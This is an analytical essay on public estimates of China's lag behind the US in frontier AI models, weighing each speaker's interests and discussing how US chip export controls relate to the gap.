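Kai-Fu Lee's June 2024 estimate is the best documented. *縮短至6個月!* ("Shortened to six months!"), published by the Hong Kong broker uSMART, describes his method. Lee used the leaderboard now called Arena, where 01.AI's Yi-Large ranked seventh. The six models above it were all American and had all been made in the previous six months. Yi-Large had beaten every older model, so Lee put the lag at six months.

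Lee used date matching, as Epoch does, but applied it to people's votes. Votes separate strong and weak models poorly, which makes a lag look short. Lee also said the lag would change. He expected GPT-5 within months and thought it might widen the lag to a year or more, but GPT-5 came out 14 months later.

He said China had cut the gap from seven to ten years down to six months, but didn't explain how he arrived at the earlier figure. That figure isn't plausible for any date since ChatGPT's launch. A seven-year lag in November 2022 would have put Chinese labs at the level of 2015, before Google researchers invented the transformer, but Chinese labs were training large transformer models by 2021.

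In October 2024 Lee estimated the gap at five months, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). He counted from May, when OpenAI had released the version of GPT-4o that his new model, Yi-Lightning, had just passed. In June he had counted from models that were still ahead of his, so the change from six months to five is little evidence that the gap had narrowed. He also left out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had appeared in preview a month earlier and which no Chinese lab had matched. Lee praised o1 in the same conversation and said that companies in both countries were racing towards it.

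01.AI trained on 2,000 chips and its American rivals on 100,000, so he thought that holding the lag at about six months would be a good result and didn't predict that it would shrink.

By March 2025 he had lowered his estimate of China's lag behind the US to three months. TechForge (2025) quotes him as telling Reuters that China had earlier been six to nine months behind "in everything". He credited firms such as DeepSeek with working out how to use chips and algorithms more efficiently, according to The Edge Malaysia's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US to three months* (2025).

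DeepSeek's reputation now mattered to Lee's sales. At the October launch, he had promised that 01.AI would never abandon pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Five days before Reuters published his estimate, he told Bloomberg that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would probably be the only Chinese companies still doing pre-training, according to his account in NetEase's *彭博社对话李开复* ("Bloomberg talks to Kai-Fu Lee"). He compared DeepSeek's model to the core of Windows and 01.AI's platform to the rest of the operating system. Still, his estimate of three months was reasonable for that spring, since R1 had followed the full o1 by about six and a half weeks and the smaller o1-mini by a little over four months.

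In 2026 he returned to his earlier estimate of six to nine months. In an interview for the consulting firm Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, he said that Chinese companies spent less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones, and that most weren't trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic. The interview took place after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. CAISI's May estimate of eight months falls within his range.

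By Lee's own numbers, China was about as far behind in 2026 as it had been before DeepSeek's breakthrough. This is somewhat at odds with his remark that American export controls "do not work", which appears in *Kai-Fu Lee*, a page of interview quotations on the website CEOInterviews.AI. One would expect a constant lag if the controls kept China from catching up, though it would also fit if both countries moved at the same pace.

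His estimates of China's lag were shortest when 01.AI was selling a top-ranked model or a platform built on one, and they lengthened once the company depended less on where China ranked. But China's measured lag had also lengthened in late 2025, so both his interests and the evidence favored a longer estimate. His June 2024 estimate is the most useful because anyone can repeat its method.

He also thinks the lag is partly a choice. In *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he argued that Americans misunderstand what drives Chinese AI firms. If profit is the aim, a six-month-old model that costs a tenth as much to train may be the better business, as Mustafa Suleyman argued for Microsoft.

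### Mensch's "fairytale"

Bloomberg Television interviewed Mensch at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Asked about Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, Mensch disagreed, saying that China did very well without Nvidia's chips. He called the idea that China was behind the West a "fairytale" and said the Chinese were "very much at parity", according to the transcript on Dailymotion. Slashdot's *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says* quotes a Bloomberg report that other technology leaders at Davos had been telling politicians that China was months or years behind.

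Mensch cited no test, and his claim conflicts with the measurements. Three weeks earlier, the best Chinese model had been 8.5 months behind on Epoch's index. The close Arena votes from that March support a weaker claim, that casual users could easily miss the gap.

Parity would help Mistral, which publishes many of its models as open weights and earns money by adapting and installing them. Mensch argued that open models, including China's, had become as good as closed ones or better. That would weaken OpenAI's and Anthropic's main reason for charging more. He also said that models would eventually be free, so spending billions on training them was "a little risky". Mistral planned to invest about a billion that year, far less than its American rivals, so this argument makes its budget look prudent.

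ASML, which had become Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025, would also benefit if people believed that export controls achieve nothing. There is no sign that this influenced Mensch.

Part of what he said did go against his interest. He told a television audience that the work of Chinese labs, Mistral's closest rivals in open models, was excellent. But he added that Europe shouldn't rely on Chinese models for very critical applications, which leaves those customers to Mistral.

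He may have told Axios in Davos that Mistral's open models are two to three months behind the best closed ones. The source is Stellar Moments, a website that appears to publish machine-written summaries of interviews. If so, he was admitting a lag for his own company while denying one for China.

### When to believe an admission

American courts normally exclude statements made outside court, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so contrary to the speaker's interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

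The reasoning behind the rule is a matter of probability. An admission raises the odds that a lab trails by the ratio

P(lab admits it trails, if it does) / P(lab says it trails, if it doesn't).

Suppose a listener thinks a lab is equally likely to be trailing or level. If 60 percent of trailing labs say they trail, and 20 percent of level labs falsely say the same, the claim is three times as likely from a trailing lab, and a listener who hears it should be 75 percent sure the lab trails. If claiming to trail wins government money, so that 40 percent of level labs do it, the claim is only 1.5 times as likely from a trailing lab, and the listener should be 60 percent sure.

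The speakers in Beijing had something to gain from admitting a lag. Tang said the state could help give researchers like Lin more time for creative work, and Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power. The Chinese government was also discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200, so developers who wanted American chips had to persuade it otherwise, and a lag caused by a shortage of computing power is a good argument for imports. The same admission would hurt them in Washington, because it suggests that the export controls work.

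Admitting the lag did them little commercial harm. It might have done more, because Yao argued that businesses will pay a premium for the best model, which might do nine of an engineer's ten daily tasks correctly when a weaker one does only five. But he added that Claude may not be available in China, so a Chinese customer who hears that Qwen trails Claude can't easily switch. Investors weren't put off either. Zhipu had raised HK$4.35 billion in its share offering days before Tang spoke, according to GDN Online, and by April its shares were more than 570 percent above the offer price, Fortune (2026) reported.

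The admissions in Beijing only partly qualify as statements against interest. They are credible mainly because Lin and Tang gave specific reasons and the measured lag was growing at the time. Lin's remark that customers use up most of Alibaba's chips is especially useful because outsiders can't easily observe how those chips are used.

Alibaba's statements varied with the audience. Later in 2026 Chi Zhang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's business with financial firms, told a summit organised by Hong Kong's stock exchange that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier models, though it lagged in computing power. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reported the remark in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Zhang was speaking to investors and potential customers, while Lin was answering a moderator's question at a university's research summit.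 Both statements can be true, because Lin was forecasting who would lead and Zhang was describing the current lag, but 100 days is less than half of CAISI's eight months. Zhipu's founder also became more optimistic. Five months after his warning, Tang told Elon Musk that China would match Mythos sooner than Musk expected.

By the summer of 2026, Chinese labs had new reasons to play down their progress. The Trump administration had reportedly considered banning Chinese models outright, according to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of China's most advanced models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although lab leaders there said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing them. A lab that claimed to have reached the frontier risked restrictions from both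 governments, so a Chinese developer's claim to be trailing deserves less weight after that summer than it did in January.

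## American officials and politicians

American officials rarely make money from the size of the AI gap, but their budgets, policies and reputations can depend on it. A small lead is a reason to spend more or scrap rules, and a large one suggests the people in charge are doing well. Some officials can read classified intelligence, so they may know things that outsiders don't.

### Three statements from 2021 and 2022

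The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, delivered its final report in March 2021. According to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), the commission thought America's once dominant head start had shrunk to "just a few years' lead". The commission asked for $40 billion of federal spending as a "modest down payment" and envisaged hundreds of billions later, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

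The commission's estimate of "a few years" suited a request for money because it made the problem seem urgent but not hopeless. It probably overstated the lead in language models. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and a team led by Huawei announced PanGu-α, a Chinese model of similar size, eleven months later. But size is a poor guide to quality, and the commission was judging AI as a whole, which nobody had a way to measure.

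That October Nicolas Chaillan went much further, telling the Financial Times that the contest was "already over" and that America had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years", according to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). He had just resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer in protest at how slowly the military was modernising.

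Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, which counts heavily against Chaillan if he meant that China had the better AI in 2021. If he meant that China would be unbeatable between 2036 and 2041, it is too early to check. His complaint was mostly about how slowly the Pentagon adopted software, and a country with the world's best models can still have an army that doesn't use them. He also had a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict found that he was listed as the founder of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity start-up with federal agencies among its customers, while he was telling newspapers that some departments' defences were at "kindergarten level".

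In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, "such as advanced logic and memory chips" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). People often repeat the phrase as if it were a goal for AI models. Elsewhere in the speech he named AI as one of the technologies that mattered most, but he set no target for models and didn't estimate the gap.

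He also dropped an older "sliding scale" policy, under which America needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Schmidt's commission had recommended a target of that kind 18 months earlier, a two-generation lead in chipmaking. Measurements can show whether the country has met a two-generation target, but not whether its lead is big enough when the goal is "as large as possible". Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department introduced the October 2022 export controls.

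### David Sacks's changing estimates

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. Unlike most officials, he gave figures for lead times, and he usually discussed models and chips separately.

| Date | China's lag in models | China's lag in chips | What Sacks was arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 6 months | No figure | More American data centres |
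| 10 June 2025 | "Maybe" 3 to 6 months | 1 to 2 years (White House clarification) | Lighter AI regulation |
| 18–20 June 2025 | "Only months" | 1.5 to 2 years | Looser export rules |
| June 2026, out of office | 6 to 9 months | No figure | No "FDA for AI" |

He based the first estimate on DeepSeek's R1, which he said in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* was comparable to OpenAI's o1, released "about four months ago". He was counting from the preview of o1. Counting from the full version would have given a much shorter, more alarming figure. He left out o3, which OpenAI had shown in December 2024 but not released.

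In June he repeated the range at an Amazon Web Services event and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House then explained that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*).

Ten days later, Sacks said in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* that Nvidia was "something like one-and-a-half or two years ahead" of Huawei. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the same month that his company's chips were a generation behind. The two men roughly agreed, since a generation is about two years: Nvidia released its Hopper chips in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. Both were describing individual chips, not how many China can make.

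Sacks blamed the Biden administration's export rules for the narrow gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. The Japan Times reported that he told Bloomberg Television China had become good at evading the controls and DeepSeek had advanced in spite of them. When Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 in July, he called it a "deprecated chip" and said America should take market share from Huawei but shouldn't sell China its best chips (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). But if China was evading the controls, the government could also have enforced them better, and the size of the gap doesn't show whether relaxing them or enforcing them better was the right response.

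By June 2026, Sacks had left his post. He said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to Briefs. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that he was warning Washington against overregulation. An "FDA for AI" would test models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines.

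His estimate of the lead had grown by three months in a year, but his conclusion about regulation hadn't changed. He could say that light regulation had increased the lead. But if he thinks regulation is too risky whether the lead is three months or nine, his argument doesn't really depend on the size of the lead.

Sacks's figures were close to the measurements, even though he had a policy to promote each time. China was 3.3 months behind on Epoch's scores in late July 2025, and CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months in May 2026.

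### Trump's "by a lot" and PolitiFact's check

President Trump said three times in nine days in January 2026 that America was leading China in AI. He told CBS the lead was "by a tremendous amount", then said "by a lot" at his Florida club, Mar-a-Lago, and again at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated the claim "Half True" for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. She concluded that America had a lead, but that experts and industry leaders put it at only a few months and that China had advantages in talent and electricity.

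Some of her evidence was weaker than it looked. She quoted Sacks's estimate of three to six months, which was seven months old by then, and China's lag on Epoch's index had since grown to 8.5 months. She also treated Huang's "nanoseconds" remark as a similar assessment. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told her that a Chinese company matches the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months, a range that extends well beyond a few months.

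A lead of several months could also fairly count as "a lot". If the length of tasks AI can handle grows tenfold a year, as METR's data suggested in early 2026, a lead of 8.5 months means handling tasks about five times as long. Trump's claim was too vague to be true or false, so PolitiFact's rating depended on what it thought "a lot" should mean.

PolitiFact had a stronger case about what Trump left out. The American lead depends partly on chips, and on 13 January, the day of the CBS interview, his administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. A large lead reflected well on Trump and made those sales look less risky.

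Sacks was also in Davos on 21 January, when Trump spoke there, and said that American models and chips were better but that China had "other advantages", including power generation.

### Kratsios and Bessent

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has usually described the lead in strong terms. In May 2025 he said "We are No. 1" and described America as dominant in chips, models and applications, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump science director says US ‘dominating’ China in AI battle* (2025). In January 2026 he spoke of a "very distinct and very obvious lead", Scientific American reported.

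In May 2026 he called America the "undisputed leader", according to the transcript of the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026). He cited Beijing's order that Meta unwind its purchase of the AI start-up Manus, which he took as a sign that the Chinese knew they were behind. This is weak evidence, because a government that thought its companies were level with America's would also want to keep them.

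In the same interview, Kratsios said the administration defines winning the race as "adoption, adoption, adoption". The American lead is much less clear in adoption than in frontier models, where his word "undisputed" fits better. A researcher had told Congress the month before that Chinese models had already passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Downloads don't show how much people use a model, though, and American companies earn far more from theirs.

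He sounded less confident in July, when he defended an overhaul of federal research before a House committee that was divided over funding. The United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower", he said, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to his Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. He was talking about science and industry in general, so this didn't contradict his earlier remarks about dominance. But he had made those remarks in an interview at a business conference, and he was now stressing vulnerability to people who approve budgets.

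Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who calls himself the "point person" for economic relations with China, gave no figure for the AI lead in four public statements between May and November 2026. He used the lead in two ways.

Bessent's first use of the lead was as bargaining strength. During the Beijing summit in May, he said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that it was why China wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He repeated the argument in June (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His argument is a guess about Beijing's motives. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, gave a different reason in May, saying that the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together. Guo had a reason to present the countries as equals, and neither statement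 is evidence about the gap.

The second was as a warning. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, above safety or job losses. In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). That claim assumes a country that falls behind can't catch up. China went from 14 months behind in May 2024 to only a few months behind the following January, which suggests a country can, unless the next stage of AI is very different. By November, a week before a summit in Shenzhen, he was talking about a "constructive relationship" and exchanging methods for testing models, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

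*US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in June that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks, both Republicans, also feared China was eroding the lead. Each had sponsored a bill to restrict chip exports, and a shrinking lead is one of the best arguments for such a bill.

### Sullivan's six months and the supply of chips

At Harvard in October 2026, Sullivan credited America's six-month lead largely to chips. He said China's own output was about 4 percent of Nvidia's, but that smuggling and remote access (renting computers in other countries) raised its effective share to nearly 40 percent.

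We can test whether these numbers are consistent with ln *R* / ln *G*, the formula that converted computing power into time for Anthropic's forecast. *R* is again the leader's advantage in computing power. *G* is the yearly growth factor, which is about 4 if training budgets stay constant and about 12 if they triple each year.

| China's computing power relative to the leader's | *R* | Lag if *G* = 12 | Lag if *G* = 4 |
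|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (own production only) | 25 | 16 months | 28 months |
| 40% (with smuggling and remote access) | 2.5 | 4 months | 8 months |

Six months is in the middle of the second row, so his estimate of the lead is consistent with his estimate of chip supply, though he may not have worked it out this way. If nothing leaked through the controls, the same arithmetic would give a lead of more than a year, as the first row shows.

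The calculation is rough. It assumes that all of Nvidia's output goes to American labs, although Nvidia sells worldwide and Google designs its own chips. It leaves out distillation. It also counts a Chinese chip as equal to an Nvidia chip, which overstates China's position.

Sullivan's 40 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that China received roughly 10 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022. If Nvidia supplies at least half of the world's AI computing power, 40 percent of its output would be at least a fifth of the total. Rented computers in other countries may explain some of the difference. The Harvard Crimson gives no source for Sullivan's figure.

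If he is right, about nine-tenths of China's effective supply comes through smuggling and remote access. That conclusion is awkward for him because his administration wrote the rules, so it is more believable than his praise for what chips have done for the American lead. He has defended the Biden administration's China strategy elsewhere, telling the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that its blueprint was to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry. But he can also blame the smuggling and remote access on poor enforcement by his successors. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access only in November 2026, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

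Ylli Bajraktari, who had led Schmidt's commission, called the race "neck and neck" at the same event, five and a half years after the commission's report gave America a lead of a few years. He based this on what he called the Chinese "playbook", in which Chinese firms copy, steal or distil a technology, build it at home, and then sell it very cheaply around the world, as they did with 5G equipment, drones and solar panels.

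The comparison is reasonable for adoption, because low prices and scale mattered at least as much in those industries as having the best product. It doesn't show that Chinese models are as good as American ones, and Bajraktari agreed that they weren't. His think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that America must compete harder, so a close race supports its argument. He wanted Washington to be more "aggressive" in building shared technology with allies.

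### Kyle Chan's testimony

On 16 April 2026 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified that Chinese models were behind American ones "by several months or more" (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*).

The estimate has no upper limit, so it is hard to get wrong. Chan's explanation was more useful than the number because he gave sources that anyone can check. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Per year, the four companies' spending is about 37 times Alibaba's. Chan said the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if the race depended only on computing power.

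He then told the committee that China was running several races at once, and that its policymakers weren't mainly aiming for human-level AI. Chinese firms were working on cheaper models, wider adoption, robots and Chinese-made chips. Chinese labs were short of computing power, so they had to find ways to use it more efficiently, such as models that use only part of their parameters for each word.

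At the hearing, which was about theft, Chan accepted that distillation was serious and that the government should prevent it, but he said it couldn't fully explain Chinese progress. American researchers recognise some of the Chinese labs' innovations as genuine. Chan also said export controls had slowed Chinese labs in the near term, but that the labs still trailed closely and the controls had pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips had 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023.

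China's largest chipmakers aimed to raise advanced production fivefold within one to two years. On Sullivan's figures, that would raise China's output from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 20 percent if Nvidia's output stayed flat, which it won't. Chan himself expected individual Chinese chips to stay well behind for the foreseeable future.

Researchers have interests too. Chan's subject gets more attention when Congress worries about China, and describing several races instead of one creates more need for expert explanation. But he wasn't defending a policy of his own, and he didn't use the gap to argue for one particular demand. He asked for more electricity, American open models, computing power for universities and safety talks with China, most of which would make sense whether the gap was four months or ten.

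### Officials after they leave

Former officials don't have to defend the current government, but many still work on the causes they had in office. Keith Krach led the first Trump administration's campaign to persuade allies not to buy Huawei's 5G equipment. In August 2026 he said that America still led in AI but that Huawei's expansion abroad was helping China narrow the gap (Compton, 2026, *China narrows America’s AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint*).

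Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in the same administration and is now at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. On 6 December 2026 he told CNN that China was about seven months behind, according to IANS's *Pottinger* (2026). He blamed Nvidia's chips for keeping the gap that small, and called the controversy over how they reached China the largest national security scandal in his memory. He argued that each extra month of lead gives America time to protect its digital infrastructure before Chinese models can help break encryption.

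His reasoning about time is sound, but the scandal doesn't explain the whole seven months. China would be further behind without any American chips, but nobody can say how much further without knowing what distillation and China's own engineers contribute.

### Whether classified information gives better figures

Pottinger, who once had access to some of the government's most secret intelligence, said "I usually hear the figure seven months", which matches Epoch's published average for 2023 to 2025. Sacks based his first estimate on the release dates of two public models. Sullivan had been out of office for 21 months when he spoke at Harvard, and Trump had revoked his security clearance in early 2025.

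Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, discussed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He checked Moonshot's claims against the American and British governments' published test results. In all these cases, the former or serving official relied on public information.

The only public intelligence judgment in this debate was much vaguer. A Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2021) cited Western intelligence assessments that China was likely to dominate AI and several other technologies "within a decade or so". America is still ahead about halfway through that decade, but the forecast runs until about 2031.

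Secret information can settle an argument about who is ahead. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said the Soviet Union was winning the race to build long-range missiles. By September 1961, American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few and that the United States was ahead. Analysts could count the missiles in those photographs, but intelligence agencies probably find it harder to judge how good an AI model is than to track smuggled chips and new data centres. Judging the models that Chinese labs publish does not require secret information, because anyone can test them.

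Officials could have a real advantage with unreleased models. Kratsios said in May 2026 that the government was working out how to use Mythos to protect its systems, a month before the public could use a model of that strength. An official who counted from the internal frontier would therefore put China further behind than the public tests do, by up to three and a half months in that case. (Chinese labs hold models back too, but a lab that is trying to catch up has less reason to wait.)

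Officials who named a number estimated the lead at three to nine months, close to the public measurements or a little below them. They may know a better figure that they can't disclose. Trump's "by a lot" and Kratsios's "very obvious lead" would fit a larger private estimate, but also ordinary boasting.

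## One gap, opposite conclusions about chip exports

In 2025 Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei both described China as close behind the United States in AI. Huang concluded that Washington should let Nvidia sell more chips there, and Amodei concluded that it should allow fewer sales. In June 2026 David Sacks called the American lead "only six to nine months". That October, Jake Sullivan credited a lead of about six months largely to American chips. Basing a chip policy on the length of the lead requires an assumption about what chips do for AI models, and few speakers state theirs.

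### Four arguments

| Argument | Who has made it | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is small, so the controls have failed and America should sell chips | Huang; Sacks in June 2025 | China would be about as close without the controls, and more chips wouldn't bring it closer | Chinese labs fall back when chips run short |
| The gap is small, so the controls must tighten | Amodei; Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks | China is close because of leaks that Washington can stop | The gap stays small after the leaks close |
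| The gap is large, so selling older chips is safe | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick; Sacks in July 2025; President Trump | Older chips can't do the work of newer ones, even in large numbers | A Chinese lab reaches the frontier on older chips |
| The gap is large, so the controls work and should stay | Sullivan | The gap would be much smaller without the controls | The gap was as large before the controls, or money and talent explain it |

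Sacks is in two rows because he put Chinese models only months behind but Chinese chips up to two years behind. Both can be true if China is either getting good chips from abroad or doing very well with weaker ones. In the second case, better chips might close the remaining gap in models, which is a reason not to sell them.

Huang's own account weakens the argument that older chips are harmless. He told Dwarkesh Patel that labs had trained most current models on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200 that Trump agreed to sell.

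Timing is a problem for Sullivan's argument. According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), some experts thought American technology was at least three years ahead when the controls began in October 2022. The controls can't have created a lead that already existed, though they may have preserved part of it.

All four arguments are about finished chips. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* suggests that this may be the wrong focus, because Chinese factories couldn't produce even their present small output without foreign chipmaking tools, and the Trump administration had done almost nothing to restrict those further. If so, H200 sales matter less than China's access to the machines it uses to make its own chips.

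### The H20 in 2025

The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher). Lutnick defended the reversal on CNBC on 15 July. He ranked the H20 "fourth best" among America's chips and wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips", according to *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025). The aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

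Three days later the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could produce, and that the ban should have stayed in place. A group of national security professionals made a similar case on 28 July in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2025). They called the H20 a "potent accelerator" of Chinese AI and denied that it was outdated.

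Lutnick and his critics barely disagreed about how good the H20 was. His plan was to get Chinese developers addicted to it, which would only work if it was better than Huawei's chips. They disagreed about what those developers would do with a better chip, and a measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models provides very little evidence about that. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* described the open question as how addicted the Chinese were willing to become. Within weeks, Beijing urged firms not to buy the H20.

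Huang was lobbying hard. "I'm sure he's pitching the president all the time", Lutnick said that August, according to Newsio (2025). The 15 percent payment agreed that month gave the US government a financial interest too. On Huang's estimate of the Chinese market, it would be worth $7.5 billion a year from Nvidia alone.

### The H200 from December 2025

Trump raised the share to 25 percent on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He promised to "keep America's lead in AI" and pointed out that American customers were already moving to Blackwell chips and would soon have Rubin, the next generation, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Neither Blackwell nor Rubin was part of the deal, Fortune (2025) reported. On the same day, a federal court unsealed a case involving $160 million of smuggled H100 and H200 chips, according to *BIS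 H200 Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data centre contractor Introl.

The official rule followed on 15 January 2026. Until then, the Commerce Department had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips separately. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

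- sales to China won't delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need;
- total shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers, so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country.

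The cap of one half probably matters most. It depends on American purchases of the same chip, so it stops rising once American customers stop buying H200s. But it doesn't limit China's total computing power, which also includes domestic, smuggled and rented chips.

The bureau justified the rule by the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", and added that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Neither reason included an estimate of the lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, instead made Lutnick's argument, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

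Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200 chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. The American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler later pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

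The formula ln *R* / ln *G*, from the earlier discussion of Anthropic's forecast, gives a rough estimate of how much these sales could shorten the lag. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same raw processing speed as an H100 but more memory. Two companies with full allowances would have 200,000 H200s, or a tenth of that total. If *G*, the yearly growth of effective computing power, is between 4 and 12, a tenth more computing power shortens the lag by two to four weeks.

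That is less than the uncertainty in any published estimate of the lag, so the effect of such a sale won't be visible in those estimates. But the calculation treats all of China's chips as one pool, and 100,000 extra chips could make a much bigger difference to a single lab.

### Closing the rental route

A Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Washington addressed foreign routes to these chips twice in 2026. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that anyone selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence. Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole, while Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) said Chinese firms might have been able to buy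 Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months.

The rule on renting took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion to China.

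According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule. The bureau called the United States "the global leader" in advanced computing and said the rule would stop others from exploiting American technology. It tightened the controls in November for much the same reason it had loosened them in January, which was to preserve American superiority.

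### What a gap in months can't show

To measure the effect of the export controls, we would need to know how far behind China would be if Washington had never imposed them. If China is eight months behind now, it might have been two months behind without the controls, or seven. It might even have been further behind, if the resulting chip shortage forced Chinese labs to become more efficient.

Changes to the controls also take a long time to affect models. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had designed that chip to meet the October 2022 limits, and Washington didn't ban it until a year later. People often cite DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as proof that the controls failed, but it was evidence about their first, leaky version. Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, and the first deliveries under Chinese licences came eight months later.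 The buyers then had to install the chips and train models on them, so no estimate of the gap made in 2026 can show whether the sales were a mistake.

American sales policy is a poor explanation for two changes in China's lag on Epoch's index. The lag more than doubled in the last five months of 2025. Washington had lifted its April ban on H20 sales by August, which makes it harder for supporters of controls to attribute the increase to the ban. The lag shrank again when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, two days after Kessler told Congress that hardly any H200s had been exported.

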